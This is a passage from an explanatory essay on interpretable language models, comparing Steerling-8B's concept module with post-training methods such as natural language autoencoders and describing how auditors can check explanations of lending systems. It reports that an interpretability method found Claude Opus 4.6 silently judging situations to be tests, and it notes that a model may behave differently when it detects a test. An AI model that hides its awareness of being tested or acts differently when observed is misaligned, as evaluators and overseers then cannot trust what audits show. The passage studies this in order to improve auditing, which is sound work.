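A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to produce explanations could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this objection, because whatever is labelled "state elections" does enter the score, but the label could still be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, which is the leakage problem again.

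Madsen and colleagues did test the names, by asking people to rate how well each one fitted a list of words typical of its concept. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested. This is good evidence that the names suit the training text, but weaker evidence that they describe what the model does with each concept. To test that, the team had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name, and the average was 3.81 out of 5.

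Any loss in ability is harder to establish. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the same work, compares the model with others of similar size before any of them were trained to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues report results for the instruction-trained versions on different tests.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after it |
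|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other six models, which fits Guide Labs' claim of roughly 10%. Afterwards it scored 26% below the average of the five that had results. The other models all used more compute than Steerling-8B and had different training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the concept module. They are also old and far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026.

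Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training small models with and without the module. They conclude that making a model readable raises its error by a small amount that does not grow with model size. This is encouraging, but Steerling-8B used about a thousand times as much compute as the runs used to forecast its error, and its error was slightly higher than forecast (2.72 against 2.61). The module also makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, so the small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. The claim needs a test on two large models that differ only in the module.

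### Why frontier developers analyse models after training

A developer of frontier models can therefore choose between an extremely inefficient method that makes small circuits readable and an efficient one that leaves most of the network opaque. Neither helps when a model already exists and needs checking before release, but analysis after training does, without making the model less capable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model translates a snapshot of its internal activity into ordinary text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The translations revealed cases in which the model took a situation to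 be a test but didn't mention this in its answer.

Nothing in this training directly rewards a true description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Madsen and colleagues criticize analysis after training more broadly. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier that looks for a concept in a network's internal activity, can succeed even if the network never uses the concept. Sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into simpler features, can give different features when started from different random numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, leaves open whether current methods are good enough to catch the most serious failures.

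Ordinary networks may be easier to interpret than researchers used to think. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that many individual units in dense language models respond to few inputs, have short descriptions and behave predictably. If this holds for frontier models, developers will have less reason to use special architectures. However, a description of a unit is far from an exact account of a prediction, which a GAM provides.

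### Auditing a model one cannot replace

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with readable models does little to help an auditor decide whether a lender's existing system treats applicants fairly. A new GAM trained on the same loans could show whether the lender needs a black box, but not what the current one does. The auditor could also fit a GAM to the system's scores, but this would be a post-hoc explanation. However readable, it could attribute the scores to the wrong features, as may have happened when ProPublica modelled COMPAS scores.

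An auditor who can submit applications can test whether such an explanation is faithful. Two conditions from Madsen and colleagues work well here. The explanation must predict how the output changes when someone changes the input, and the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained to handle.

Suppose the auditor's GAM implies that $5,000 of extra debt lowers a score by 12 points. The auditor can submit 500 real applications twice, with and without the extra debt. If nearly all the scores fall by about 12, the curve is a fair description. If the drops range from 0 to 40, the curve is an average of different effects, and the auditor should look for subgroups that need separate curves. The auditor would learn little from adding debt to people with no loan accounts, because the system may never have encountered applicants with that combination.

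Testing individual cases can also reveal effects that feature curves miss entirely. If the lender's system computed the parity of three binary features, a GAM fitted to its scores would have flat curves, as if none of the features mattered. Yet changing any one of them would reverse the decision for every applicant.

Language models are harder to audit from outside, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The hidden test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 was found through access to the model's internal activity, which a vendor may refuse to give.

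Even a sound audit applies only to the version the auditor examined. Since equally accurate models can work differently, the auditor has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor retrains the system.
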